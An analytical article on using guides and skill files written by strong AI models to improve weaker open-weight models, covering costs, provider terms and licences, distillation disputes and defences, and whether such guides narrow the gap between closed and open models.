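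Fine-tuning is easier to justify when it produces a better student. *WorkFactory* (2026) describes training Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on traces from the open-weight GLM-5.3. The Qwen model's Elo rating on GDPval-AA, a benchmark of professional tasks, rose from 879 to 1483. The trained model cost an estimated 3.1 cents per task to run, but this excludes the cost of the traces and the training, so a break-even point can't be calculated from it. The paper also has no guided student for comparison.

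Another option is to have the student reason for longer. In *Learning by Doing*, all three student models passed more tasks on a benchmark of office operations with skills at low reasoning effort than without skills at maximum effort. The same was true in most of the other comparisons.

### Waiting for cheaper models

The price of a given level of performance falls so fast that a user may do better to wait. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), written for the research group Epoch AI, estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. The estimated rate is 75-fold a year when a score is first reached and slows to 4.7-fold a year after two years. *The Price of Progress* (2025) gives a lower estimate of 5- to 10-fold a year.

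Guided Luna is 8.3 times cheaper than its teacher. If the price of a given score falls 13-fold a year, an unaided model with the teacher's score would be that cheap in about 10 months, since log 8.3 / log 13 is 0.83 years. It would take 6 months if prices fell 75-fold a year, and 16 months if they fell 5-fold. On the spatial puzzles, guided Haiku cost 60% as much as Sonnet, so at the 13-fold rate the guide gives a lead of only two or three months.

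The falling price also raises the number of tasks needed to break even. If the cost of teacher-level work falls smoothly 13-fold a year and the guided student's cost stays the same, the saving per task shrinks from 2.56 cents to nothing over the ten months, averaging 0.86 cents. Recovering the $6.50 spent on the guide and the paired runs then takes about 760 tasks, or two and a half a day. A user with fewer tasks would do better to pay for the teacher and switch to cheaper models as they appear.

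This calculation is somewhat biased against the guide, because student models get cheaper too. GPT-5.6 Luna became 80% cheaper on 30 July, while Terra became only 20% cheaper. In September, *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models* (Franzen, 2026) reported that GPT-6 Luna costs $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens, half the older Luna's reduced input price and less than half its output price.

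Roodman and Bye's estimate comes from tests of mathematics, science and games, and they caution that benchmarks are an imperfect proxy for market costs. Spreadsheet work may follow a different trend. Waiting for a cheaper model also doesn't remove the need to give it knowledge that belongs to one organisation, such as a bank's refund rules.

### Tests, replacements and hardware

Labour can easily outweigh all the token costs described so far. If a person paid $40 an hour needs five minutes to write and check each of 100 test cases, the tests cost about $333. That raises the break-even point for D-Skill's spreadsheet guide from about 250 tasks to about 13,000. A guide made without an answer key still needs such tests before anyone can know that it works, as Pawelek found with his loan rubric.

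Some of the work must be repeated when the student model changes. In *Teaching the Harness* (Liu and Wu, 2026), Claude Sonnet 5 studied a student's failures, tested possible causes, and kept a skill only if the student did better with it on practice tasks. The teacher's part cost $0.39 per run. But when two students, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Gemini-3.8-Flash, swapped skills, each did better with its own. The evidence from other methods is mixed, so a guide needs to be tested again on each new student, though it may not need to be rewritten.

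New student models come out often. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B came out in April 2026, and Alibaba released its successor, Qwen4 35B A3B, on 4 December. A day later, ModelIndex's *Qwen4 35B A3B API Pricing & Speed* (2026) listed the new model from $0.04 per million input tokens and $0.30 per million output tokens, less than half of what most hosts had charged for the older one in November. Between the two releases, a user with slightly more than one task a day would have reached the 250 tasks needed for a guide for the older model to pay for itself. The successor may also need less help, which would reduce the benefit of keeping the guide.

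When an organisation runs the student on its own hardware, the cost per task depends on how many tasks the machine completes, because an idle machine costs as much as a busy one. Liu and Wu leave the cost of processor time out of their break-even calculation, and Ozdayi and Wadhwa do not give a cost for the Qwen model they ran themselves. For example, a machine that costs $2 an hour must complete 800 tasks an hour to match a hosted price of 0.25 cents per task. Below about 70 tasks an hour, it costs more than paying Terra to do the work. An organisation that cannot send its records to an outside company may still choose its own machine. The relevant comparison is then with the unaided student, because the organisation cannot give the work to the teacher.

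## Who may do it: access, terms of use and licences

Cost is only one reason to move a task to an open-weight model. The lender in Pawelek's experiment wanted to keep bank statements on its own computers. Some customers of closed models negotiate zero data retention, under which the provider does not store what they send. However, Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* allow it to designate certain models as "Covered Models" and to keep and review customers' inputs and outputs from those models for safety, even if it has promised zero retention.

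Running the student locally protects only the data it handles. To write his checklist, Pawelek compared the student's scores with Claude's for the same applications, so Claude had to read those applications in some form. An organisation with stricter rules would need invented or anonymised practice cases, and the guide might then miss problems that occur only in real ones. Renting the student from a hosting company also sends the data outside the organisation.

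A downloaded model works without an internet connection and stays the same until its user replaces it. That stability helps anyone with a guide, because a guide fitted to one model may work less well on its successor. With a closed student, the provider decides when the model changes. Under OpenAI's services agreement of May 2025, the company must notify customers of an update that materially reduces what the service can do. A customer who objects has five business days to give notice of leaving.

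Some users also want to avoid depending on one supplier. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* allow the company to end a contract for any reason with 30 days' notice, and to suspend a customer who would become materially more expensive to serve. Its *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025), which cover individual subscribers, allow it to withdraw the service without notice.

### Access to the teacher

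With instruction transfer, the user still depends on the teacher model until the guide is written, and each provider decides who may use its models. Anthropic serves only the countries and regions on its list, and its customers must cooperate with identity checks. In September 2025 it also began refusing companies more than half owned by entities from unsupported regions such as China, wherever those companies are based. Under Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service*, developers may use the service only from an available region.

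Even in a supported country, users may not have access to the strongest teacher model. Anthropic offers some models and features only to customers it has approved for special programmes, which can have extra terms. A lab can also keep a model for its own staff. Outsiders then benefit from that model only if the lab publishes something the model wrote.

Google's *Additional Terms for Generative AI Preview Products* let customers use some unfinished products only for testing and forbid them to disclose the output to third parties, which rules out publishing a guide. Google exempts many models when customers use them through its enterprise agent platform, including Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3 Pro, the teachers in Badhe and Shah's experiment.

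Users without access to a closed teacher can try an open-weight one. In D-Skill's spreadsheet test, a guide based on DeepSeek-V4-Pro's traces helped the Qwen student almost as much as one based on GPT-5.6 Terra's. Both teachers had an existing spreadsheet skill, so the result may not hold for tasks where the teacher has to find the method itself.

### Do the terms cover a guide?

Customers of Anthropic and OpenAI own the text they receive. Anthropic transfers its rights "subject to Customer's compliance" with its terms. ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Business Terms*, from a service that tracks changes in such documents, shows that the version dated 1 January 2026 still gives customers ownership. But each provider restricts what a customer may build:

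| Terms | What the customer may not do |
| - | - |
| Anthropic, commercial | Use the service to build a competing product or service, including to train competing models |
| Anthropic, consumer | Use the service to develop competing products or services, including to develop or train any AI models |
| OpenAI, May 2025 | Use output to develop AI models that compete with OpenAI's products and services |
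| Google, Gemini API | Use the service to develop models that compete with it |
| Google, general terms | Use AI-generated content to develop machine learning models or "related AI technology" |

The Gemini API wording dates from 23 March 2026 and was still current in October, according to ConductAtlas' *Gemini API Terms of Service*.

The argument that a guide falls outside these bans depends mostly on the word "models". Reading a guide does not change a student's weights, so the user has not trained a model and arguably has not developed one. Anthropic's help page *Can I use my Outputs to train an AI model?* supports this reading. It allows customers to use outputs to power features in their own products and to improve internal workflows, but not to train general-purpose chatbots. A lender that puts a checklist written by Claude into Gemma's prompt seems to be improving an internal workflow.

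The argument that a guide can break the rules is strongest for Anthropic's commercial terms, because they cover products and services as well as models. Anthropic lists training after the word "including" and specifies elsewhere in the document that this word is not limiting. Suppose a company sells a coding agent that runs on an open-weight model and comes with a library of guides written by Claude. The company has trained nothing, but it has used Claude to build a product that competes with Claude Code. Anthropic also forbids customers to support third parties' attempts to do this, so a consultant who produced the guides for the company could be in breach too.

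Google's general terms may go further. A skill file could count as "related AI technology", and Google's ban on developing such technology is not limited to competing uses. OpenAI's and Google's bans on "developing" competing models are harder to apply to a guide. Developing a model could mean more than training it, but it is a stretch to include building a system around an unchanged model.

The permissive reading seems stronger when an organisation uses a guide for its own work, and the restrictive one when a guide is part of a product that competes with the teacher. No court or regulator appears to have ruled on the question. A dispute might never produce a public ruling, because Anthropic and OpenAI both require arbitration, which is usually private. A customer who guesses wrong could lose access to the service. Under OpenAI's May 2025 agreement, customers who break these restrictions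 also lose the usual protection against claims for lost profits, although their liability is normally still capped at 12 months' payments.

The terms are clearer about training, which gives instruction transfer a legal advantage over weight distillation. Anthropic lets customers train tools that don't compete with its models, such as sentiment classifiers, but prohibits training models designed for open-ended text generation. The same page also forbids training or developing any AI model without written permission, which is not fully consistent with the allowance for non-competing tools. OpenAI's older *Business terms* made exceptions for in-house classifiers and for fine-tuning OpenAI's own models. Fine-tuning a general-purpose Qwen model on Claude's traces therefore carries much more legal risk than giving Qwen a guide drawn from the same traces.

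### Licences on published skill files

Users who download a guide instead of commissioning one also need permission from its author. The Agent Skills standard is open, but it only describes how to lay out a folder. Each author chooses a licence for the contents and can name it in an optional field at the top of SKILL.md.

Anthropic released many of its example skills in 2025 under an open-source licence, but kept its skills for Word, PDF, PowerPoint and Excel files proprietary. The 2025 licence for the spreadsheet skill makes use of the skill subject to the customer's agreement with Anthropic, and forbids users from keeping copies outside Anthropic's services, making derivative works or distributing the files. Anyone can read the skill online, but a user bound by this licence is not allowed to load it into a harness that runs Qwen.

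The Skill Transfer method involves copying and editing, so a business that used it to adapt the spreadsheet skill for a small open model would need Anthropic's permission or a legal exception, such as those copyright law makes for some research.

OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) set a similar rule for "Licensed Materials", which are software, code, data or other works that customers download and install on their own systems. Customers may use them only with OpenAI's services, may not modify or redistribute them, and must delete them when the agreement ends. An open-source licence on a component overrides these limits where it grants more rights. OpenAI doesn't mention skill files, so it is unclear whether one that comes with Codex counts as Licensed Materials.

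Licences protect the wording of a guide better than its content, because copyright covers how an author expresses a method but not the method itself. For example, someone can learn from a proprietary skill that a spreadsheet should hold formulas instead of fixed values, and then write the same advice in new words.

US copyright may not protect the wording of a guide that a model such as Claude wrote with little human help. The US Copyright Office concluded in January 2025 that a person who only supplies prompts is not the author of the result. Anthropic's and OpenAI's contracts allow for this by transferring to the customer only whatever rights the companies have, "if any".

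### The dispute over weight distillation

The public dispute in 2026 has been about weight distillation. Developers routinely use it to make small models from their own large ones, but American labs object when competitors distill their models without permission. In February, Anthropic accused the Chinese labs DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude.

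On 17 November, Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) reported that the spread of distillation in China could weaken US limits on chip sales, because Chinese developers can build on the abilities of American models. A US Commerce Department rule that took effect two days later requires licences for some uses of advanced American chips in data centres outside China. It is meant to stop Chinese companies from renting large amounts of computing power that they cannot import.

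The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reported the effects a week later, citing unnamed people. Z.AI, also known as Zhipu, had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with roughly 3 trillion parameters, in November. One person said the release was delayed partly because safeguards against distillation were becoming more effective, and that the chip rule could push it into 2027. Moonshot expected the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it lost all its overseas computing power. The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) also listed DeepSeek among the affected companies. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* described pressure from both the US government and American labs.

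This is weak evidence that the safeguards work, since only one anonymous person cited them, and only as a partial cause. Z.AI did not immediately respond to a request for comment. Earlier that week it had released GLM-5.4, whose underlying model is about a quarter of the size planned for GLM-5.5. The company says a new design lets GLM-5.4 perform as well as models three or four times larger. If that is true, the company can still make progress without its delayed flagship.

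Refusing to serve a customer would affect instruction transfer most directly, because even a short guide requires some access to the teacher. Monitoring for suspicious use would probably catch much less. Millions of exchanges from thousands of accounts stand out, but D-Skill's spreadsheet guide took only 99 attempts by the teacher, about as many as an ordinary customer might make in a day.

The chip rule hardly affects writing or reading a guide, since a student model with 35 billion parameters can run on one machine. But it could affect which student models are available. Qwen, Kimi and GLM all come from Chinese companies, so delays at those companies would leave users everywhere with weaker open models to instruct.

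### What a provider gives up by showing less

A provider can also make its outputs less useful to anyone trying to copy its models. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic already hide their models' full reasoning or replace it with summaries. Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) measured the drawbacks of stronger protection in *The Distillation Game*.

They model the problem as a game. The provider changes the probability of each possible output so that the outputs it releases teach a student less, while staying close to what the teacher would normally write. The copier then trains a student on these outputs and gives more weight to the ones that still teach it something. If *v* is the value of an output for training, the best strategies are:

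released probability ∝ teacher's probability × e^(−λ*v*)

copier's weight ∝ released probability × e^(η*v*)

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to". A larger λ means a stronger defence, and a larger η means a more selective copier.

Calculating *v* exactly is slow, so Allouah and colleagues propose a shortcut. They run a small model alongside the teacher and treat an output as valuable if the teacher finds it much more likely than the small model does. Setting *v* = log(teacher's probability / small model's probability) turns the provider's formula into:

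released probability ∝ (teacher's probability)^(1−λ) × (small model's probability)^λ

In practice, the software applies this formula to one token at a time. Suppose the teacher gives the correct next token a probability of 80% and a wrong one 20%, while the small model gives the correct token 20% and the wrong one 80%. With λ at 0.65, the correct token's probability falls to about 40%. The provider has hidden the teacher's original probabilities, but has also made the teacher more likely to choose the wrong token.

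Allouah and colleagues compared this method, called Product-of-Experts, with an earlier and slower one, antidistillation sampling. They used a teacher model with 7 billion parameters and a student with 3 billion, and tested on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

| Defence | Teacher | Student trained on all outputs equally | Student trained mostly on useful outputs | Teacher's time to answer |
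| - | - | - | - | - |
| None | 87 | 57 | 57 | 1× |
| Antidistillation sampling | 82 | 34 | 52 | 2.9× |
| Product-of-Experts | 82 | 39 | 49 | 1.6× |

The defences lower the student's score by 18 to 23 points when the copier is simple, but by only 5 to 7 points when the copier is more selective, which is about as much as they lower the teacher's own score. The provider therefore gives its paying customers worse and slower answers in return for a small loss to the selective copier. The copiers in this test could only reweight outputs they already had, so one that could also ask new questions might lose even less.

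On a harder set of competition problems, the defences lowered the teacher's accuracy less, by at most 2 points. But answers took 2.3 to 3.9 times as long, and the selective student's score fell only from 15% to about 13%.

The defences also made the teacher's reasoning harder for people to follow. Allouah and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 rate whether a reader could identify and check each step. Product-of-Experts got more high ratings than antidistillation sampling, though fewer than the undefended teacher. Even when commercial frontier models showed only summaries of their reasoning, students trained on those summaries still gained some ability.

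These experiments all trained a student on maths problems, so they show only indirectly how a defence would affect a written guide. Hiding the teacher's reasoning would probably do little, because D-Skill's analyst worked without it. Product-of-Experts might do more, since it suppresses knowledge that the teacher has and a weak model lacks, and that knowledge is also what makes a guide useful. But customers of a closed model pay for the same knowledge, whether or not they plan to write a guide with it.

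### Copying a finished guide

A provider has much less control over a guide once somebody has it. A 2,000-token guide is about 8 kilobytes of text, while the weights of a 35-billion-parameter student model take up about 18 gigabytes even when compressed to four bits each. A person can email the guide, and a marketplace can distribute thousands of copies at almost no cost.

Ending a customer's contract does not remove the guide either, because the customer loses access to Anthropic's service but keeps the outputs it has already received. If Anthropic could show that publishing the guide broke its terms, it could act against the customer who published it. It would have a much weaker claim against people who copied the guide, for example from a marketplace, since they may never have accepted those terms.

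Someone who loses access to a teacher can keep using the guides it has already written, but must find another teacher when the task changes or a new student needs different help. If a guide could help people do something dangerous, the provider needs to stop its model from writing it, because cutting off the customer afterwards would not remove copies already made.

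## Does instruction transfer narrow the gap between closed and open models?

Anyone can copy a finished guide, so guides written by closed models could help open-weight models catch up. In the experiments so far, guides narrowed the gap for some models and tasks and widened it for others. The result depends largely on how much the stronger model improves when given the same guide.

### How far behind open-weight models are

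Researchers usually express the gap as a lag in time. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) took each open-weight model's score on an index that puts models from several years on one scale, and found the first day a publicly available closed model had reached that score. On 3 December 2026, the strongest open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, which Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. Amazon Ergo, the strongest open-weight model from an American company, scored 323 and was 177 days behind. The best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

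The lag grows by a day every day until a stronger open-weight model comes out. Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when its weights became public on 4 November. Earlier releases show no steady trend. Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind at release, DeepSeek-R1 130 and Kimi K3 95. Raschka points out that labs may have reached these scores earlier with private models, in which case open-weight models are further behind the labs' best systems than measured here.

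Other measures mostly give longer lags. Epoch AI, which combines many benchmarks into one index, found in May that the best open-weight models had trailed by an average of four months since January. The average gap was 8 points, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a page that collects the group's findings, gives a lag of around three months in October 2025. It also lists longer lags on particular abilities, such as about 7 months for reasoning about photos of furniture assembly and 6 to 7 months for cyber tasks.

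AISI, the British government's institute for testing AI models, found that open-weight models' lag behind closed models on cyber tasks is shrinking. In its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier, compared with a lag of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. CAISI, its US counterpart, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model on cyber tasks when it came out, but still significantly weaker than the strongest closed American models.

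Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that open-weight models lag closed models by about 4.4 months on task length. The research group METR defines task length as the time a skilled person needs for tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. Closed models handle tasks about 1.74 times as long as open-weight models do, and their task length doubles every 5.5 months, so the lag is log₂(1.74) × 5.5 ≈ 4.4 months.

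Mozilla also estimates that the task length of open-weight models doubles faster than that of closed models, every 3.9 months. If both rates held, open-weight models would catch up in about 11 months. That date is very uncertain, because Mozilla describes its calculation as a simplified reproduction of METR's, and small errors in the two doubling times would change the date substantially.

Tests with public questions probably make open-weight models look closer to closed models than they are. *How far behind are open models* measures, across 17 benchmarks, the time between a closed model first passing a score threshold and an open-weight model passing it. This lag was 4 to 6 months on benchmarks with public questions and 8 to 10 months on those with private ones. Developers may train on public questions, deliberately or not, or adjust a model until it does well on them. Hosting errors could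 also explain part of the difference, because people who run private tests often use outside companies to host Chinese models, and those companies may run a model slightly wrong. The lag was smallest around January 2025, when DeepSeek-R1 came out, and grew after that.

The trend also depends on the choice of benchmarks. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, an article from the research firm SemiAnalysis, warn that designers build each benchmark to distinguish between the models of the day, and that it stops being useful once models master it. They therefore compare models within three periods, which they call early scaling, reasoning and agentic. In each period, a closed lab pulls ahead with an advance, and other labs then work out what it did. Open-weight models took half as long to catch up with the first closed model of each period as they had in the period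 before. On this account, a lag measured just after an advance will be longer than one measured a few months later.

The testers behind these scores give every model the same problems and much the same general-purpose software, but no guide made for the task. Instruction transfer could therefore help open-weight models a great deal in practice without changing the 93 days.

### The argument for a narrower gap

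The argument that guides will narrow the gap rests on four claims, and the last is easy to miss:

- Closed models can write useful guides.
- Open-weight models can follow them.
- The text spreads freely.
- The guides help closed models less than they help open-weight ones.

Closed models can write useful guides, but a guide from a stronger model does not always help a weaker one. GPT-5.5's guides helped the 35-billion-parameter Qwen model only after GPT-5.5 had revised them using that model's results. *OpenSkill* reports a test in which Opus 4.6 wrote skills by three methods and four weaker models used the files unchanged. Three of the four were open-weight: Qwen 3 Coder, DeepSeek V3 and Mistral Large 3. Skills from two of the methods transferred well, but with skills from the third, AutoSkill, the models did worse than with no skill.

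The best open-weight models follow guides nearly as well as closed ones. In *Evaluating Frontier-Model Agent Skills with Open-Weight Models in a Science Gateway*, Thareja, Rynge and colleagues (2026) used a closed frontier model to write skills for Pegasus, a system that runs long chains of scientific computations, and offered the skills to scientists through a chat service. New users without credits for a closed model needed an open-weight one, which research computing centres could serve at no cost.

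Thareja and colleagues tested 21 open-weight models on 17 tasks. Their software used the service as a scientist would, scored the results and reported recurring failures to the frontier model, which led to five changes in the skills. The top five models were close in quality with one attempt per task, although their typical response times differed twelvefold. In repeated trials, the best open-weight model scored 0.76 at building workflows and Claude scored 0.82, an execution gap of 6 points. Showing whether the skills narrowed the original gap would also require both models' scores without them.

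Some open-weight models follow guides badly. Shaposhnikov, Gorinova and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Evaluating Agentic Skills at Scale*, gave 19 models about 1,000 tasks based on some 500 public skills. Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded how closely each solution followed the skill, from 0 to 100. GLM 5.1 scored 85.0, close to Opus 4.8's 88.0, while Kimi K2.6 scored 60.1 and Nvidia's small Nemotron 3 Nano scored 25.2.

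A model's general ability does not determine how well it will follow a guide. Kimi K2.6 and GLM 5.1 score about the same on Epoch AI's index, at 152 and 150 points. Someone choosing a student model from a leaderboard could easily pick Kimi and get much less from the same skill than with GLM.

Written instructions spread easily, though contracts and licences may restrict them, and they reach users of closed models as well as open ones. The 500 skills that Shaposhnikov and colleagues tested came from about 100 organisations, including Anthropic and Google, under licences that let anyone reuse them. A Claude user can install these files as easily as a Qwen user can, so the size of the gap depends on how well each model uses them.

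### When the stronger model reads the guide too

If both models receive a guide, the gap between them changes by the difference between their lifts:

new gap = old gap − (weaker model's lift − stronger model's lift)

Suppose a closed model leads an open-weight model by 20 points, and a guide raises the open-weight model's score by 10. If the same guide raises the closed model's score by 4, the gap falls to 14. If it raises the closed model's score by 15, the gap grows to 25, even though the open-weight model has improved just as much.

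These cases look the same in an experiment that gives a guide only to the student. The "gap closed" measure has the same limitation because it holds the teacher's score fixed. It is a good measure for a user deciding whether a cheap student can replace the teacher as it works today, but it can mislead someone who wants to know whether open-weight models are catching up.

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, analysed the same problem for the falling cost of training. They write a model's performance *p* as a function of the money *i* that its developer spends on computing power for training:

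*p* = *f*(*i*)

Better chips and algorithms raise *f* over time, which has two effects. The access effect is that a given level of performance costs less to reach, so more developers can reach it. The performance effect is that the same amount of money buys more performance, which also benefits the largest spender. An ability can therefore spread widely while the leaders stay ahead.

The comparison is only an analogy, because a guide doesn't train a model. A weak model with a guide can reach a score that used to require a stronger model, which resembles the access effect. The stronger model may also score higher with the guide, which resembles the performance effect.

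The leader's advantage shrinks when there is a limit to how well a task can be done. Pilz and colleagues give the example of software that recognises handwritten digits, which passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s. The leader had almost nothing left to gain, so others could catch up. A guide for a task that a closed model already does almost perfectly can help only the models behind it. Consistent with this, *SkillNet* (2026) reports that skills helped eight models, four of them open, more reliably on hard tasks than on easy ones. This is likely because the models could already solve many of the easy tasks alone.

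Whether the gap matters depends on the use. A bank that wants its refund rules applied correctly needs a model that is good enough for the task, even if a better one exists. Pilz and colleagues argue that in a contest such as financial trading or a lawsuit, even a small lead can bring most of the reward. For misuse, the open-weight model's absolute capability matters more than the gap, because the closed provider's safeguards do not cover instructions that somebody uses on an open-weight model.

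### Opus and Qwen

In Ozdayi and Wadhwa's experiment, the gap between the open-weight Qwen3.5-27B and Claude Opus 4.5 shrank when both received the entries that Opus had written. Each gap in the table is Opus's score minus Qwen's, where a perfect score is 1.

| Task | Opus's gain | Qwen's gain | Gap without entries | Gap with entries |
| - | - | - | - | - |
| Table matching | 0.022 | 0.263 | 0.389 | 0.148 |
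| Spatial puzzles | 0.080 | 0.004 | −0.062 | 0.014 |
| Word grouping | −0.019 | 0.006 | 0.144 | 0.119 |
| Competition maths | 0.021 | 0.022 | 0.085 | 0.084 |
| All problems | 0.026 | 0.070 | 0.139 | 0.095 |

The overall gap fell by about a third, from 0.139 to 0.095. Qwen closed half the gap when compared with Opus working without its entries, but that comparison overstates how far the two models converged.

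Almost all of the convergence came from table matching. On spatial puzzles, Opus used its own notes to overtake Qwen. Whether guides appear to spread ability to open models or to help the closed frontier model therefore depends on the task.

The overall result may also be partly luck. The standard error is about 0.030 for Qwen's gain and about 0.013 for Opus's. The gains differ by 0.044, and if their errors are independent, the standard error of that difference is about 0.033. With 119 problems, a difference of that size could easily arise by chance.

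The gap was smaller, at 0.056, when both models used the shorter collection that Opus had pruned. Qwen scored 0.818 with it and Opus scored 0.874. But the pruned collection helped Opus less than the full one, which a user of Opus could keep. If each model uses the collection that suits it better, the gap is 0.077, which is still a reduction of 45%. This comparison slightly inflates both models' scores, because it involves choosing their collections after seeing the test scores.

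### GPT-5.4 and two smaller models

Lan and colleagues found an example of the opposite when they also gave the strong model, GPT-5.4, the spreadsheet guides they had adapted for smaller models. The table shows the percentage of spreadsheet tasks each model passed.

| Smaller model | Guide | GPT-5.4 | Smaller model's score | Gap |
| - | - | - | - | - |
| GPT-5.4-mini | none | 59.0 | 48.0 | 11.0 |
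| GPT-5.4-mini | original | 67.5 | 39.5 | 28.0 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | adapted for GPT-5.4-mini | 81.3 | 51.5 | 29.8 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | none | 59.0 | 15.5 | 43.5 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | original | 67.5 | 25.5 | 42.0 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | adapted for GPT-4.1-mini | 76.5 | 48.5 | 28.0 |

The guide adapted for GPT-5.4-mini raised that model's score by 3.5 points over its unaided score, but it raised GPT-5.4's by 22.3, so the gap between them grew from 11.0 points to 29.8. If GPT-5.4 had kept using the original guide while GPT-5.4-mini used the adapted one, the gap would have been 16.0 points, and the adapted guide would have seemed to leave the two models closer than the original did.

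In this experiment, GPT-4.1-mini started 43.5 points behind GPT-5.4. The same guide raised GPT-4.1-mini's score by 33 points and GPT-5.4's by 17.5, narrowing the gap to 28 points.

Lan and colleagues suggest that the strong model benefited because it knew the missing steps but took them inconsistently, and that the rewritten guide made it more reliable. This fits with Opus's improvement on spatial puzzles when it used its own notes. A strong model can also carry out each step with fewer mistakes, which would explain why reminding it of a step helps more than reminding GPT-5.4-mini of the same step.

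If each score comes from one run of the 200 test tasks, the growth of 18.8 points is nearly three times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be chance. But the score of 81.3 cannot come from one such run, which would give a multiple of 0.5. It may be an average of several runs, or it may come from a different number of tasks, which would make the comparison less exact.

This comparison shows how a guide can widen a gap between models, but all the models in it are closed, so it doesn't measure the gap between closed and open models. Lan and colleagues also tested pairs of open-weight Qwen models, but only the smaller model of each pair received an adapted guide. With the original guides, Qwen3.5-122B's lead grew from 33.0 to 44.0 points over Qwen3.5-4B on spreadsheets, and from 53.4 to 66.7 points over Qwen3.5-2B on data analysis.

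The shared original guide widened the gap in six of the experiment's eight combinations of a weaker model and a test, left it unchanged in one, and narrowed it by 1.5 points in the other. The set-up favours this result, because Lan and colleagues deliberately started from guides that already helped the strong model, but many published guides are probably similar.

### Public skills on eight open-weight models

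The larger test by Shaposhnikov and colleagues compares closed and open models on the same tasks, with and without the relevant skill. The overall score gives equal weight to how closely the solution followed the skill and whether it achieved the goal. Opus 4.8, the strongest closed model in the test, improved from 76.6 to 92.7 with the skill. The table shows how far each open-weight model trailed it.

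| Model | Score for following the skill | Gap to Opus 4.8 without skills | Gap to Opus 4.8 with skills |
| - | - | - | - |
| GLM 5.1 | 85.0 | 5.9 | 1.6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 77.5 | 8.5 | 6.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 73.2 | 9.2 | 8.8 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 60.1 | 7.6 | 16.6 |
| MiniMax 2.7 | 59.0 | 14.2 | 18.6 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 57.3 | 19.2 | 21.9 |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 46.8 | 28.4 | 36.3 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 25.2 | 44.5 | 55.1 |

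The skills narrowed the gap for three open-weight models and widened it for five, although every model improved. The three that gained on Opus were those that followed the skills most closely, partly because following the skill counts for half of the overall score. Still, Kimi K2.6 began closer to Opus than either DeepSeek model and ended much further away than both.

Shaposhnikov and colleagues conclude that skills close the gap between cheaper and frontier models, and they say this also holds for open-weight models, with GLM 5.1 as their main example. Their results support the conclusion for GLM and, more weakly, for DeepSeek. They work at Tessl, which runs a registry of skills, so they have a commercial interest in the answer.

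The test often overstates how useful skills are. It derives its grading rules from the skill, so a model without the skill loses marks for not guessing the author's preferences. For example, one skill requires Hugging Face's current command name, hf, and unaided models reliably used the old name. Such a rule is worth knowing, but not knowing it doesn't make a model less capable.

The grades for achieving the goal avoid most of this problem, but Opus 4.8 already scored 93.3 without skills and could gain little. With skills, GLM 5.1's gap to Opus fell from 3.0 points to 0.3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro's fell from 5.0 to 1.9, while Kimi K2.6's grew from 4.0 to 5.5. Shaposhnikov and colleagues say their automatically generated tasks may be too easy to separate strong models, so the near tie between GLM and Opus might not hold on harder ones.

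Two other features of the test limit how far its results apply. The researchers told each model that relevant skills were available, but in everyday use a weaker model might not open them. The skills were also public files from companies and other organisations, and the researchers did not choose them for being written by a closed model. The results are therefore more direct evidence about whether shared text narrows the gap than about whether text written by closed models does.

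### Is a closed teacher necessary?

If an open-weight model can write the guide, a smaller model can improve without gaining abilities from closed models. In D-Skill's spreadsheet and household tests, guides based on the open-weight DeepSeek-V4-Pro's attempts helped the small Qwen student about as much as guides based on the closed GPT-5.6 Terra's.

This weakens the argument about closed and open models in two ways. An open teacher might have produced part of the improvement that researchers credit to a closed one. And the lag compares the best open-weight model with closed ones, so it doesn't shrink when a guide helps a small open-weight model like Qwen3.6-35B-A3B match a larger one like DeepSeek-V4-Pro at spreadsheets.

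Such a guide does make the ability available on cheaper hardware. According to Epoch AI, as of August 2025, models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card catch up with frontier models within a year or less. A guide could shorten that wait for a particular task, whether an open or a closed model wrote it.

A closed teacher should matter most for tasks that no open-weight model can do, but D-Skill did not test any such task. DeepSeek-V4-Pro could already do both kinds of task well with the skills it had been given. Comparing open and closed teachers on a task that only a closed model can do might give a different result. Both teachers' instructions might also fail, if the students could not carry out the closed model's method.

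### One task at a time

A guide raises a model's score on the tasks it covers, but not on the many unforeseen tasks where a better model would also improve. To close a general gap, an open-weight model would need a useful guide for every kind of task on which it trails, and would have to find the right one each time.

Guides sometimes help with closely related tasks. Lan and colleagues tested their adapted spreadsheet guides on a different test, where models answer questions about a table by writing into a spreadsheet cell. GPT-4.1-mini answered 69.2% correctly with its adapted guide and 44.4% with the original. GPT-5.4-mini improved only from 75.6% to 77.6%. The gain came from habits that both tests need, such as writing to the correct cell. There is no score without a guide for comparison, so some of GPT-4.1-mini's gain may come from removing harm that the original guide did.

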